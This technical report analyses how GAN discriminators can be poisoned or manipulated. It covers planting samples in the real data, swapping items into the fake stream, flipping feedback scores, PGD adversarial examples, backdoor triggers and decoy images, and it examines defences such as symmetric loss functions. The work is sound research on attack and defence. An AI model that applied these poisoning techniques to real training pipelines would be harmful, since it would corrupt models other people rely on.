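# Poisoning and manipulating the discriminator in adversarially trained generative models

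## How a discriminator trains a generator, and where an attacker can interfere

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into synthetic samples such as images. The other, the discriminator, takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from a set of real data rather than the generator. Training pushes the discriminator to separate the two sources, and pushes the generator towards samples that the discriminator scores as real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method with experiments on handwritten digits, faces and small photographs. Within a few years researchers were using GANs to sharpen low-resolution pictures, turn aerial photographs into maps and fill in rough sketches.

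The discriminator is a classifier and has the well-studied weaknesses of classifiers. An attacker can corrupt what it learns during training, which is known as poisoning, or craft inputs that it misjudges once trained. In a GAN, the discriminator's output is also the generator's training signal, so the generator learns the discriminator's errors. Downstream models, which are trained on the generator's output, can then inherit those errors.

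### The objective and the updates

Write $p$ for the distribution of the real data and $g$ for the distribution of the generator's samples. The generator $G$ maps random noise $z$ to a sample $G(z)$, and the discriminator $D$ maps any sample $x$ to a score between 0 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues defined the game between them with a single value function:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

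The first term reaches its maximum, zero, when the discriminator scores every real sample 1, and the second reaches its maximum when it scores every generated sample 0. Updates to the discriminator raise $V$, while updates to the generator lower it only through the second term, since $G$ does not appear in the first.

Training alternates between the two networks. The training program draws a batch of noise vectors and a batch of real samples, computes the gradient of $V$ with respect to the discriminator's weights, and moves those weights a small step in the direction that increases $V$. After $k$ such steps, it draws fresh noise and moves the generator's weights one step in the direction that decreases $V$. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k=1$, which requires the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion in every round would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset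 it would overfit. Alternating keeps the discriminator near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly. In the early rounds, the discriminator assigns the generator's poor samples probabilities near zero, and the second term of $V$ goes flat. For these rounds, Goodfellow and colleagues recommended training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same fixed point and a much stronger gradient.

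Practice has varied since. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2017) preferred updating both networks simultaneously, one step each. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave the networks separate learning rates and proved that, under certain assumptions, training then converges to a local equilibrium, where neither network can reduce its own loss by slightly changing only its own parameters. In some variants, the discriminator outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability and is called a critic.

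What does a fully trained discriminator output? Hold the generator fixed and look at one sample $x$. If the discriminator's score there is $y$, that sample contributes $p(x)\log y+g(x)\log(1-y)$ to the value function. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p(x)/y=g(x)/(1-y)$, and solving for $y$ gives the optimal discriminator:

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+g(x)}$$

So the optimal score is the share of real samples among all the samples that look like $x$. It is above one half where real data are more common than generated data and below one half where they are rarer. Where the two are equally common, the score is exactly one half, and those inputs form the discriminator's decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted $D^*$ into the value function and obtained $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p$ and $g$, a measure of difference that is zero only when two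 distributions coincide. The generator therefore does best when it copies the data distribution exactly ($g=p$), and the discriminator then scores every input at one half.

### One channel from the data to the generator

By the chain rule, the gradient used to update the generator's weights is a product of two parts: how the discriminator's score responds to each pixel of a generated image, and how each pixel responds to the generator's weights. Real data affect this gradient only through their earlier influence on the discriminator's weights.

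Goodfellow and colleagues counted this as an advantage because training never copies pieces of real examples directly into the generator's parameters. In the tutorial, Goodfellow likened the generator's situation to reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's score as the reward. Unlike in the usual case, the generator receives the gradient of the reward as well as its value, and the reward function keeps changing as the discriminator learns. He also suggested that the discriminator is more like a teacher than an adversary, because it estimates the ratio of real to generated density and passes that estimate to the generator.

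The central fact about GANs for security is that the generator has no second source against which to check the discriminator's estimates. If the discriminator scores some kind of image too high, training moves the generator towards producing that kind of image, exactly as it would if such images were common in the data. Heusel and colleagues, arguing for separate learning rates, say that the discriminator has to learn a new pattern before the pattern can pass to the generator. This also applies to patterns an attacker introduces.

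### Three outcomes, worked through

Suppose, for example, that a sample can take only three forms, A, B and C. Half of the real data are A and half are B, so $p=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$. Partway through training, the generator still produces some C, with $g=(0.4,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. The optimal discriminator gives A and B a score of $0.5/(0.5+0.4)\approx 0.56$ and gives C a score of $0/(0+0.2)=0$. Each further update moves the generator away from C, until it reaches $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$.

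Now let an attacker replace 10% of the "real" set with copies of C. The discriminator learns from the mixture

$$p'=0.9\,(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)+0.1\,(0,\,0,\,1)=(0.45,\,0.45,\,0.1)$$

and its score for C rises from 0 to $0.1/(0.1+0.2)\approx 0.33$. The scores for A and B slip a little, to $0.45/0.85\approx 0.53$. Since the optimum for the generator is to match whatever the discriminator has learned to treat as real, training now settles at $g=p'$, and the generator outputs C 10% of the time, for good.

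In this example, the generator's share of C falls from 20% to 10% with the attack, and would have fallen to zero without it. If the generator had been producing C only 5% of the time, the optimal score for C would have been $0.1/0.15\approx 0.67$, and training would have increased that share.

The attack also works in reverse, through the samples that the discriminator sees as fake. Leave the real set clean, and let the attacker swap 20% of the fake stream for real examples of B. The discriminator then compares $p$ with

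$$f=0.8\,(0.4,\,0.4,\,0.2)+0.2\,(0,\,1,\,0)=(0.32,\,0.52,\,0.16)$$

Its score for B falls from 0.56 to $0.5/(0.5+0.52)\approx 0.49$ because genuine examples of B now count as evidence that B is fake, while its score for A rises to $0.5/0.82\approx 0.61$. At equilibrium, the whole fake stream, including the attacker's share, must match the real data, so $0.8\,g+0.2\,(0,\,1,\,0)=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$. This gives $g(A)=0.5/0.8=0.625$, $g(B)=(0.5-0.2)/0.8=0.375$ and $g(C)=0$. The generator produces only outcomes that occur in the real data, but it produces B a quarter less often than B occurs there. This shortfall grows with the attacker's share of the fake stream, and once that share reaches half, the generator stops producing B.

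| Situation | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Generator's output at equilibrium (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 10% of the real set is C | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 |
| 20% of the fake stream is real B | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 |

In either case, a developer who watches only the training curves would conclude that training had succeeded. At both corrupted equilibria, the discriminator scores every sample it receives at one half and the value function equals $-\log 4$, just as after a perfect clean run.

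All of this assumes an optimal discriminator and a generator that can represent any distribution. Real networks meet neither assumption. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an overview of the field, notes that developers may not train the discriminator to its optimum in practice, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their proof concerns distributions, while actual training adjusts the weights of a network with limited capacity. Images can also resemble one another, unlike A, B and C, so a real discriminator that learns to accept one poisoned image will probably score similar images higher too, which would help the attacker. But GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator covers only a few of the common kinds of sample, and a 10% group of planted images could be among those it drops. The toy numbers are best read as showing the direction and rough size of the effect.

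### Points of access

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, lists six capabilities that an attacker on a predictive model may have: control of the training data, labels, model, test inputs or source code, and the ability to send queries. The list also applies to a discriminator, which is a predictive model. But unlike an ordinary classifier, a GAN's discriminator receives generated samples and sends feedback to the generator during training. It is therefore more useful to sort attacks on the discriminator by where the attacker reaches the training loop than by capability.

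- The real data. The attacker inserts or alters samples in the set that counts as real, as with outcome C above. This takes no access to either network, only to something that ends up in the dataset.
- The labels. There are two kinds. Every sample that reaches the discriminator carries a mark of "real" or "fake", and in a conditional GAN, where both networks also receive a class label such as "cat" or "seven", the class label is open to tampering as well.
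- The fake stream. The attacker swaps or edits the samples that the discriminator receives as the generator's work, as with outcome B. This usually requires a foothold inside the training process.
- The returned feedback. The attacker changes the scores or gradients on their way back to the generator. The discriminator itself may be perfectly accurate.
- The weights. The attacker edits or retrains a network directly, for instance by supplying a pretrained model that others build on, or by submitting a corrupted update in joint training.
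- The inputs to a finished discriminator. Somebody may keep the discriminator after training and use it to detect fakes. The attacker then leaves its training alone and alters the samples it has to judge.

The effect of false real/fake labels follows from a formula in Goodfellow's tutorial, where it serves an innocent purpose. Developers sometimes soften the labels, training the discriminator towards 0.9 instead of 1 on real data, to keep it from becoming overconfident. Goodfellow warned against doing the same on the other side. If the target for real data is $1-\alpha$ and the target for fakes is $\beta$ instead of 0, the optimal discriminator becomes

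$$D^*(x)=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,p(x)+\beta\,g(x)}{p(x)+g(x)}$$

With $\beta=0$, the softening only scales the scores down. With $\beta$ above zero, it also changes their shape, giving a positive score to samples that the generator produces but the data do not contain. Training then partly rewards the generator for producing what it already produces. An attacker who relabels a random tenth of the fakes as real creates the same average loss as a developer who sets $\beta=0.1$. In the three-outcome example, this raises the score for C from 0 to 0.1. Planting copies of C raised it to 0.33, but relabeling does not require the attacker to supply any images.

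An attacker who can edit the generator's weights can bypass the discriminator. *The Devil is in the GAN* (2021) describes attacks that make a generator produce chosen outputs on the attacker's command, including one that needs only a copy of a pretrained generator and no training data. The paper also tested adding the unwanted outputs to the training set, but meeting both of the attack's objectives that way proved difficult in its experiments. Poisoned data, unlike direct edits, affects the generator only through adversarial training.

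An attacker's goal is separate from the point of entry. The crudest goal is to degrade the generator until its samples are useless, which NIST classifies as an availability attack. A second is to bias the generator, which can leave every individual sample looking fine while some group, like outcome B, goes missing. A third is to plant a backdoor during training, so that the model behaves differently only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The fourth is evasion, in which the attacker does not interfere with training but gets a fake past a finished discriminator or makes it reject something real. NIST's taxonomy also covers privacy attacks, but those extract information from a model and do not corrupt it.

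NIST observes that, among the attacks on classifiers in the literature, only backdoors require control of both the training data and the test inputs, since the attacker has to plant the trigger and later present it. A generator can loosen that requirement because it can, in principle, carry the trigger into a downstream model's training set without the attacker tampering with that set directly. *VAGUEGAN* (2025) describes perturbations so small that the discriminator extracts nearly the same features from a poisoned image as from a clean one. The poisoned images pass as real, and the gradients then reinforce the perturbation in the generator.

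Much of the literature on GANs and poisoning is about a different problem, in which the attacker uses their own GAN to generate harmful training data for someone else's classifier. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) is an example.

### Joint training, a standard attack and two yardsticks

Several attacks on discriminators take place in federated learning, a form of joint training in which participants keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones, whose photographs and typed messages are useful for training and too private to upload. Hospitals have a similar reason to want it. Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, runs in rounds. The server sends the current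 model to a random selection of participants. Each one trains it for a few passes over its own data and returns the resulting parameters, and the server takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $w^{k}_{t+1}$ stands for the parameters that participant $k$ returns, $n_k$ for the number of examples it holds and $n$ for the total. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of two neural networks gave a bad model when the networks had different random starting points. When both started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either network. FedAvg relies on this, so participants start each round from the server's copy. It needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than sending a single gradient step at a time.

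Federated training appeals to an attacker because the server never sees the data. McMahan and colleagues named corrupted updates from participants as a practical problem but left it outside the scope of their work, so plain FedAvg does not check the updates it receives. Suppose ten participants have equal amounts of data. If one of them shifts a parameter by 1 and the others leave it alone, the average moves by only 0.1. If that participant submits a shift of 10 instead, the average moves by 1, as though all ten had shifted the parameter by 1.

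Attacks on finished discriminators use adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has altered, often slightly, so that a network misjudges them. The standard way to compute them is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Starting from an input $x$, the attacker repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

in which $L$ is the network's loss, $\theta$ its weights, $y$ the correct label and $\alpha$ a small step size. Every pixel moves by $\alpha$ in whichever direction increases the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls the result back into the permitted set $S$ around the original, typically the images in which no pixel differs from its original value by more than some $\varepsilon$. Taking one full-sized step and stopping gives an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method.

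Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established PGD's status in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, which would make resistance to PGD a reasonable test of resistance in general. Their digit classifier trained on PGD examples kept over 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks, and their classifier for small colour photographs kept 46%. This defence is also called adversarial training, although it involves no generator.

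To attack a discriminator with projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker chooses a loss that increases with the score the discriminator gives a fake image. PGD then changes the image's pixels by following the gradient of that loss. Ordinary GAN training uses the same gradient to update the generator's weights, which affect every image it produces, while PGD changes only one image. An attacker who has a copy of the discriminator can compute this gradient directly.

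To judge whether an attack has damaged a generator, researchers mostly report the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their learning-rate rule. It runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, a network pretrained on photographs, and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

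A lower FID is better, and identical statistics give a score of zero. Heusel and colleagues distorted images with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and found that FID rose steadily as the images got worse. It also rose as they mixed more unrelated photographs into a set of faces, which suggests it could help detect crude poisoning.

FID has two limitations that matter for attacks. It summarizes a whole set of images, so a backdoor that appears in only a handful of them, or only on a trigger, may hardly change the score. The score also depends on which images serve as the reference. The generator in the first attack above, whose output is 10% C, would score perfectly against the poisoned dataset and badly against a clean one.

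LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images instead of two sets. It runs both through a pretrained network and adds up the differences between their internal features, using weights fitted to human judgements of which images look alike. Lower values mean a closer resemblance. Attackers report LPIPS to show that a person glancing at a poisoned image would not notice the change, which a cap on pixel changes does not fully establish. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel can exceed the cap and go unnoticed, while a faint regular pattern can stay within it and still be visible on a plain background.

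## Tampering with the discriminator's feedback

An attacker who changes only the feedback sent to the generator can mislead it even while the discriminator itself trains correctly. Xu, Li and Jegelka (2018) believed their paper, *Robust GANs against Dishonest Adversaries*, was the first to treat this attack formally. They call the discriminator and the attacker together a "dishonest discriminator" because the generator has no way to distinguish the two.

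Xu and colleagues acknowledged that the threat was mostly hypothetical at the time, because developers usually trained both networks offline with unaltered feedback. They expected it to matter once training data was held in private databases, where a contaminated connection or a privacy rule could distort the discriminator's feedback. Distributed designs already sent this feedback over a connection. In *MD-GAN* (2018), a server holds the generator, each worker holds a discriminator and its own data, and the server averages the workers' feedback. Anyone who controls a worker or its connection could alter that feedback. Some workers may also return meaningless feedback without intending harm, a case that *Attacks and Defenses for Free-Riders in Multi-Discriminator GAN* (2022) examines.

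### A few flipped scores

The simplest attack flips scores at random. With probability $q$, the generator receives $1-D(x)$ instead of $D(x)$, so a fake that the discriminator scored 0.05 is reported as 0.95. (Xu and colleagues call this probability $p$, but this report uses $p$ for the real data.) The gradient passes back through the altered score, so a flip also reverses the gradient's direction.

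Xu and colleagues ask what the generator would ideally learn from such feedback if the discriminator were always optimal, $D^*=p/(p+g)$. On average, the generator then minimises

$$(1-q)\big\{\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log D^*]+\mathbb{E}_{g}[\log(1-D^*)]\big\}+q\big\{\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log(1-D^*)]+\mathbb{E}_{g}[\log D^*]\big\}$$

The first pair of braces holds the ordinary value function, which equals $2\,\mathrm{JSD}-\log 4$, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Moving a share $q$ of the weight to the second pair adds $q$ times the difference between the two. That difference contains only logarithms of the ratio $D^*/(1-D^*)$, which is just $p/g$. The objective therefore becomes

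$$2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,g)-\log 4-q\,\big\{\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert g)+\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert p)\big\}$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert g)=\mathbb{E}_p[\log(p/g)]$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it has no upper limit. It is infinite when the data contain something that the generator never produces, and the reverse version, $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert p)$, is infinite when the generator produces something that the data never contain. Both enter the objective with a minus sign, so the objective has no lower bound for any $q$ above zero. A generator that drops a whole kind of image reaches minus infinity, so the attack makes mode collapse an optimal solution.

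The paper's main text gives the value of this objective at the true distribution as 0, but its appendix gives $-\log 4$. The appendix is right, because all three divergences are zero when $g=p$ and only $-\log 4\approx-1.39$ remains. The lemma still holds, since minus infinity is lower than either value.

But the lemma describes only the minimum of the objective, which a generator may never reach. Suppose the data are half A and half B, and the attacker flips 10% of the scores. By direct calculation, the objective is 0.12 higher for a generator that produces 90% A than at the true distribution, and 0.16 higher for one that produces 99% A. It falls below its value at the true distribution only when fewer than about one sample in 5,400 is B. A generator that starts close to the true distribution would therefore have to increase its objective considerably before it could collapse.

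This can be made general. For small differences between $g$ and $p$, measure the gap by the chi-squared distance $\chi^2=\int (g-p)^2/p$. Twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence is then about $\chi^2/4$, and the two Kullback–Leibler divergences add up to about $\chi^2$, which gives

$$-\log 4+\left(\tfrac14-q\right)\chi^2$$

The true distribution is still a local minimum when $q$ is below one quarter, a point the paper does not make, but becomes a local maximum above that. This approximation holds only while the generator stays within the range of the data. If the generator gives any probability to something that never occurs in the data, $\mathrm{KL}(g\Vert p)$ is infinite, and most of what an unfinished image generator produces probably never occurs in the data.

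### Which fakes move the wrong way

Real training differs from the lemma in one important respect. Each generator update holds the discriminator fixed, and the real-data terms then have no effect on it. For a single fake with score $D$, the expected loss is

$$(1-q)\log(1-D)+q\log D$$

and its derivative with respect to $D$ is $(q-D)/\big(D(1-D)\big)$. The generator moves so as to lower the loss. When $D$ is above $q$, the derivative is negative and the update raises the fake's score, as it should. When $D$ is below $q$, the sign changes and the update lowers the score further. With 10% flips, training makes every fake that scores under 0.1 look even more fake.

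This calculation, which also goes beyond the paper, is clearer in terms of the raw score $s$ that the discriminator computes before squashing it into a probability, $D=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The gradient with respect to $s$ is $-D$ with honest feedback and $q-D$ with flips. For a very poor fake, the honest gradient is almost zero, while the flipped one is almost $q$. Nine honest responses with near-zero gradients cannot outweigh one flipped response with a large gradient in the wrong direction.

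Goodfellow and colleagues recommended maximising $\log D$ in early training because of this same flat region. This alternative loss also changes the attack's effect. With flips, its gradient on the raw score is $D-(1-q)$, so at $q=0.1$ the updates go in the wrong direction only for fakes that score above 0.9, and poor fakes still improve. The risk is then to kinds of image that the generator makes too rarely, since the discriminator gives those the highest scores. Xu and colleagues used the original loss for the standard GAN in their robustness experiments, so its failures there may be milder or absent in GANs trained with the alternative.

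The fixed discriminator also changes the result near the true distribution, where every sample scores close to one half. With the original loss, an update goes wrong only when the score is below $q$, so training stays stable for any flip rate under one half, compared with one quarter for the lemma's objective. Without flips, this gap would not exist, because the optimal discriminator maximises the same quantity that the generator minimises, and small changes in the discriminator then do not affect it. With flips, the two no longer optimise the same quantity. Neither threshold helps a generator at the start of training, when the discriminator can easily score almost all generated samples below 0.1.

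### Objectives that cancel a flip

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to replace the logarithm. They write the value function with a general increasing function $f$ in its place, so that the generator minimises the average of $f(1-D)$ over its fakes, and then require $f$ to be odd around one half:

$$f(\theta)=-f(1-\theta)$$

The simplest example is the straight line $f(\theta)=\theta-0.5$. With such a function, the expected loss under random flips is

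$$(1-q)f(1-D)+q\,f(D)=(1-2q)\,f(1-D)$$

For a given discriminator, flipping a fraction $q$ of its scores multiplies the generator's gradient by $1-2q$ and has no other effect. At 10% flips the gradient keeps 80% of its size, and at 40% it keeps 20%. The gradient keeps its direction as long as fewer than half of the scores are flipped.

The table compares the three losses at 10% flips. Each entry is the average push on a fake's raw score, first without the attack and then with it. A negative number means the update makes the fake less convincing.

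| Score of the fake | Original loss, $\log(1-D)$ | Alternative loss, $-\log D$ | Linear odd loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 → −0.09 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.010 → 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 → 0 | 0.90 → 0.80 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.85 | 0.05 → −0.05 | 0.05 → 0.04 |

Research on classifiers with flipped labels had arrived at the same condition. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) describes a result by Long and Servedio that resembles Xu and colleagues' lemma. On a certain dataset that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, any nonzero rate of label flips makes classifiers trained with a family of standard convex losses no better than random guessing. The paper proposes a linear loss and proves it robust. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) states the general requirement as $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)=K$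 for some constant $K$. An odd function satisfies it with $K=0$. With more than two classes, the losses for all possible labels must add up to a constant. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) credits Ghosh and colleagues (2015, 2017) with introducing symmetric losses and with the basic guarantee that, given unlimited data, the best classifier for the corrupted labels is also the best for the clean ones.

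Xu and colleagues prove resistance to other distortions as well as flips. Their attacker changes a score by applying a function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself, drawn at random from a list with fixed probabilities. They call the attacker "mostly honest" if it leaves the score unchanged more than half the time. Some such limit is necessary, since no objective could extract the data distribution from pure noise.

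Theorem 5 covers a GAN whose discriminator keeps the logarithm while its generator uses an odd function. It guarantees that the best generator still matches the data, but only for distortions that leave a score of one half unchanged. These distortions may stretch the rest of the scale in either direction if they preserve its order, or reverse the scale by no more than a full flip.

Theorem 6 drops those conditions. It requires odd functions for both networks, which changes the optimal discriminator. Instead of estimating a probability, it now scores a sample 1 wherever real data are more common than fakes and 0 wherever they are rarer. The most damaging distortion is then to turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, and because $f(0)=-f(1)$, one lie of that kind cancels exactly one honest score. If $h$ is the share of honest feedback, the generator's objective is at least

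$$(2h-1)\,f(1)\int |p(x)-g(x)|\,dx$$

When $h$ is above one half, this is positive unless $g=p$, where the objective is zero. So the generator still does best by copying the data, whatever the remaining feedback contains.

The linear objective is close to that of the Wasserstein GAN, a widely used variant whose critic outputs unbounded scores. A Wasserstein critic must also limit how fast its score changes from one input to another. Xu and colleagues suggest that the linear objective may partly explain the Wasserstein GAN's success. They extended their own functions to unbounded scores and trained with them on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but measured image quality without any tampering.

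Theorem 6 identifies the best generator but does not establish whether gradient descent can find it. A discriminator that outputs exactly 0 or 1 provides no gradient, because small changes to a fake no longer affect its score. The last column of the table shows an early stage of this problem. At a score of 0.01, the linear odd loss gives a gradient in the right direction, but it is less than a hundredth as large as the alternative loss's gradient. The Wasserstein critic partly avoids this problem because its raw scores never flatten out at 0 and 1.

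### Gaussians, digits and photographs

Xu and colleagues first experimented with points in a plane, drawn from eight Gaussian clusters spaced evenly around a circle. They ran every setting ten times and counted a run as a success if the generator learned all eight clusters. The discriminator had four times as many neurons per hidden layer as the generator, to approximate the theory's optimal discriminator. They compared the standard GAN with several odd objectives, some steeper near the midpoint and some flatter, at flip rates of 0, 20% and 40%.

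The odd objectives learned the eight clusters under attack wherever they had learned them without one, even at a 40% flip rate. The number of training steps they needed rose with the flip rate, as one would expect from a gradient scaled down by $1-2q$. Xu and colleagues allowed 50,000 steps without flips, 100,000 at 20% and 180,000 at 40%.

The results for the standard GAN depended on weight clipping, a common way to stabilise training that caps the size of the discriminator's weights at a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the standard GAN only partly fooled the discriminator even without an attack, and made much less progress with 20% flips. At 0.05, its results came close to those of the odd objectives. At 0.01, the discriminator was too weak for any of the generators to learn much from it.

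Xu and colleagues left open the question of why clipping helps, but conjectured that distortions do less harm to scores near one half. The wrong-direction calculation supports this conjecture. Clipping to 0.05 keeps the weights so small that every score stays close to one half and above both flip rates, so on average no fake moves in the wrong direction.

The second experiment used MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and a more complicated attacker. The attacker left 70% of the feedback honest and replaced the score with its flip, its square root or its square 10% of the time each. Theorem 6 covers this attacker, but Theorem 5 does not, because square roots and squares change a score of one half. Without an attack or clipping, the standard GAN and the odd objectives both learned to draw all ten digits equally often. Under attack, the odd objectives still did so, but the standard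 GAN collapsed to what looked like a single repeated output, and its discriminator separated real from fake perfectly. After about 15,000 steps, the discriminator's scores had been so extreme for so long that the generator's gradients exploded and caused numerical errors.

Repeating the wrong-direction calculation for this mixture of distortions gives a threshold of about 0.097, which depends mostly on the flips and hardly changes with the square roots and squares. Any fake that the discriminator scored below that value moved away from the data, which made the discriminator's task easier and its scores more extreme. Clipping again made the standard GAN work over a limited range. Under attack, the standard GAN failed completely with clipping thresholds above 0.1 or below 0.01, while the odd objectives worked across a wide range.

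The CIFAR-10 results fit the theory less well. The attack left 60% of the feedback honest, and both the standard GAN and an odd GAN produced images that looked like the real photographs with or without it. Yet in every case the discriminator scored real images near 1 and generated ones near 0. According to the theory, this means that none of the generators had learned the distribution. The wrong-direction calculation also predicts that the flips should have driven the standard GAN's fakes away from the data. Xu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator relied on faint patterns that people do not see. The scores suggested some learning early on, before they reached their extremes, so the generators may have learned to produce realistic images during that period.

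The evidence for odd objectives comes from eight clusters of points and one set of digits. With ten runs per setting, even ten successes rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. No later GAN study seems to repeat the test on larger images or with the alternative generator loss.

### Noise added for privacy, and noisy rewards

Some of the best later evidence comes from researchers who deliberately corrupt the feedback to protect privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can influence a published model, usually by adding random noise during training. In *GS-WGAN*, Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020) added the noise to the feedback passed from the discriminator to the generator. Their method clips the gradient for each generated image to a maximum length of 1, adds Gaussian noise and then passes it to the generator. *A Unified View of Differentially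 Private Deep Generative Modeling* (2023) describes a category of such methods, including one in which several discriminators vote on a coarsened version of the gradient.

GS-WGAN uses a Wasserstein loss to preserve information in the gradients, not to defend against attackers. With a standard GAN loss, Chen and colleagues measured an average gradient length of 12 with a spread of 10, so cutting the gradients to a small fixed length would discard much of their information. The Wasserstein loss, combined with a penalty, keeps the critic's gradients near length 1, so they need little cutting. At a privacy level of $\varepsilon=10$ (a lower $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy), the generator reached an FID of 61 on MNIST. A convolutional classifier trained on its images recognised 80% of real digits, compared with 99% when trained on real images. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures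 of clothing, the FID was 131 and the accuracy was 65%, compared with 91% when trained on real images.

A generator can learn something useful even when all the feedback it receives is noisy, though downstream models are noticeably worse. Part of that loss would probably remain without the noise, since the comparison is with real images rather than with an unprotected GAN. This is also a milder test than Xu and colleagues' attack, because Gaussian noise averages out to zero, whereas flipped scores push the generator in the opposite direction from honest ones.

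A closer match for the flips comes from the training of language models. Developers often have a model write many solutions to a programming task, run automatic tests on them and reward those that pass. Tests make mistakes, and Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked how many mistakes such training can tolerate. In their analysis everything depends on

$$J=1-(\text{false positive rate})-(\text{false negative rate})$$

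When $J$ is positive, correct solutions take over and noise mainly slows the process, but when $J$ is negative, wrong solutions take over. If the tests flip good and bad verdicts with the same probability $q$, $J$ is $1-2q$, which is also the factor by which flips shrink the gradient of an odd objective. The factors match because the reward enters this kind of training linearly. Rad and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter language model on Python tasks with artificial noise, and its accuracy on held-out problems rose or fell according to the sign of $J$, as predicted.

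*Mirage or Method?* (2025), however, found that a model's tolerance of bad rewards depended on how well it already suited the task. The language model Llama3.1-8B, for example, did not improve meaningfully at mathematics when trained with spurious rewards. A generator at the start of training has no ability at all, so it may be closer to Llama3.1-8B than to a language model that can already solve some of its problems.

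### When the attacker chooses the samples

All the guarantees for odd objectives assume that the attacker draws each distortion independently of the sample. This assumption may not hold in practice. Rad and colleagues point out that rewards produced by AI models can contain systematic biases as well as random errors, and a deliberate attacker has good reason to concentrate on one group of images.

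If the flip rate varies by sample, as $q(x)$, an odd objective multiplies each sample's gradient by $1-2q(x)$. This factor is negative wherever $q(x)$ exceeds one half, whatever the average flip rate. Suppose an attacker reverses the feedback for every handwritten seven and leaves the rest alone. If a tenth of the generated digits are sevens, 90% of the feedback is unaltered, a far higher share than in the MNIST experiment. Every seven still moves the wrong way at every step, while the other nine digits train normally.

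Xu and colleagues did not test an attack of this kind. It would be harder than random flips because the attacker would have to recognise the sevens among the generated images, but a participant running one of the discriminators in a distributed GAN already receives those images. Averaging in feedback from many honest participants would dilute the reversed gradients only if the server also limited their size, as with corrupted updates in FedAvg.

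## Planting decoys in the training data

To alter the discriminator's feedback, an attacker needs access to the training process. Adding images to the training data can be much easier, for instance when developers collect the data from the web or from outside contributors. In *Resilience of GANs against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Rudavskyy and Miri measured how much damage this can do. They mixed specially prepared images, which they called decoys, into the set that the discriminator learns to treat as real, and trained four kinds of GAN on the mixed data.

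An ideal generator reproduces whatever an attacker plants in the training data, such as outcome C in the earlier example. It was unclear whether decoys designed to mislead a discriminator do more harm than the same amount of ordinary junk.

### Two kinds of decoy

To make an early-epoch decoy, the attacker trains a GAN for only one or two passes over the data (epochs), collects its malformed output and runs PGD on each image to raise the score that a discriminator gives it. Rudavskyy and Miri started from this output instead of random noise because noise is easy to spot, while the output of a barely trained GAN shares features with the real data. They hoped that the victim's discriminator would score these images too highly and so teach the generator to stop improving at an early stage.

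A downgrade decoy is a genuine training image modified with PGD to lower its score, so that the discriminator underrates legitimate data. Earlier researchers had proposed applying PGD to part of a GAN's training set, but the early-epoch version was new.

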